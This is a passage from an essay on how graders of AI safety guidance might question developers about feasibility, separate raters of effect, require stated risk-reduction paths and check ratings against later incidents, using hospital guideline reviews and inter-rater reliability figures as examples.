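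The redesign made the hospitals' reviews easier to run and their recommendations stronger. Staff who ran the reviews rated the efficiency of the process at 3 out of 10 before the redesign and 8.6 ten months later, though only eight to ten people answered each survey. AI graders could likewise simplify their forms and procedures without asking less of developers.

### What to ask developers

Developers know things about feasibility that outsiders don't, and a score from one to five conveys very little of that knowledge. If the guidance requires a company to have outside biologists test a model, a grader could ask the company how long it would need to arrange access, which staff would supervise the work, and how any earlier attempts went. The grader could then decide how feasible the requirement is.

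This takes more time than a rating. Shiffman and colleagues say that rating a guideline with 15 recommendations might take one person several hours, before any discussion, and a long code for AI developers would take longer. The main objection is that a company could truthfully list every obstacle and leave out the ways around them. But a grader can compare its answers with those of other developers and of the outside evaluators who would do the work. If one company says that access would take two years and another arranged it in three months, the grader can ask about the difference.

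Developers should also have to say whether a demand is unclear, impossible or costly, and support the answer:

- If it is unclear, they give two reasonable readings that would lead to different actions.
- If it is impossible, they name the missing method and describe what they have tried.
- If it is costly, they estimate the money, staff or delay involved.

Drafters can then match the remedy to the complaint, as with the ear guideline. If no one can yet meet a demand, they should also say what the company may do in the meantime.

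Checking these answers requires technical staff, and developers may refuse to disclose their costs unless the grader keeps them confidential. A more serious objection is that a reluctant company will call a demand impossible when it is only expensive. The two are also hard to tell apart, because a test that nobody could finish in a month might be merely expensive over a year. Asking what deadline and budget the company is assuming would help with some of these cases.

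### Who should rate the effect

People who won't have to carry out a measure should rate how much risk it would remove before they see any answers about how easy it is. Otherwise, a measure that sounds practical may also sound effective. A grader could follow Nuckols and colleagues, who had one group grade how the guidance was made and another judge its content, but add a proper review of the evidence and exclude anyone with a stake in the outcome.

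The cost is mainly experts' time, because a few raters aren't enough. If the reliability of one rater is r, on a scale where 1 means no random error, the reliability of the average of n raters is:

reliability = n × r / [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Brouwers and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.47 for two raters and 0.69 for five, which implies about 0.31 for a single rater. To reach 0.8, a common target, a grader would need about nine raters for each document. Ratings of AI safeguards could be even less consistent. Alaga and colleagues also note that people with the right expertise are scarce.

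Outsiders often know too little about a developer's systems to judge what works, and the developer's own safety researchers may have the best evidence. The company should therefore be able to submit test results and arguments, while the outsiders decide the score. Outsiders can have interests too. A firm that sells audits, for example, has a reason to rate them highly. Discussion among the raters can correct misunderstandings, but Alaga and colleagues warn that people may move towards the most prominent expert instead of the best argument. The grader should also publish the ratings from before the discussion for this reason.

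### A stated path to lower risk

Raters can judge effect better if the drafter writes down how each measure is supposed to reduce risk. For the biologists' test, the steps might be that the testers find a dangerous ability if the model has one, that the company acts on the finding, that its new safeguard blocks most misuse, and that people can't easily get the same help elsewhere. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. If the measure only required an executive to sign a form, the drafter would have trouble explaining how the signature leads to lower risk.

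The GovAI rubric gives credit for such a path, but a grader could go further and refuse to score any measure without one. This would make guidance longer and slower to write. It would also disadvantage broad measures such as a good safety culture, which may prevent many kinds of accident through paths nobody can list in advance.

The strongest objection is that a skilled writer can produce a plausible path for almost anything. The hospital that kept leaving sponges inside patients could have explained how its counting policy was meant to work. Graders should look for the weakest step and ask what evidence supports it. They should also ask the drafter to name a result that would show the path was wrong, such as testers getting past the new safeguard within a day.

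### Checking ratings against later incidents

Graders should keep their ratings and compare them with later incidents and near misses. After each one, a separate team could ask which measures the company had in place, which failed, and which missing measure would probably have stopped it. If measures rated high for effect fail as often as those rated low, the ratings are not very useful. Graders could also use these records to check whether outsiders predict failures better than developers do. If they don't, there is less reason to keep developers from rating effect.

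Such a check needs honest incident reports, investigators with access to the companies, and several years. Counts of reported incidents are as unreliable here as they were for airlines, so graders should compare measures within the incidents they know about.

The main objection is that common failures may reveal little about catastrophes, which are too rare to test the ratings directly. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a measure halves it. Ten developers would have a 37% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe if they didn't use the measure, and a 61% chance if they did. A decade without one would therefore be only weak evidence that the measure works.

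Graders can get more evidence by testing steps in the path that fail more often. If raters expect a filter to block 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, outside testers can make several hundred attempts and count how many succeed. A filter that blocks only 70% deserves a lower rating even if nobody has been harmed yet.
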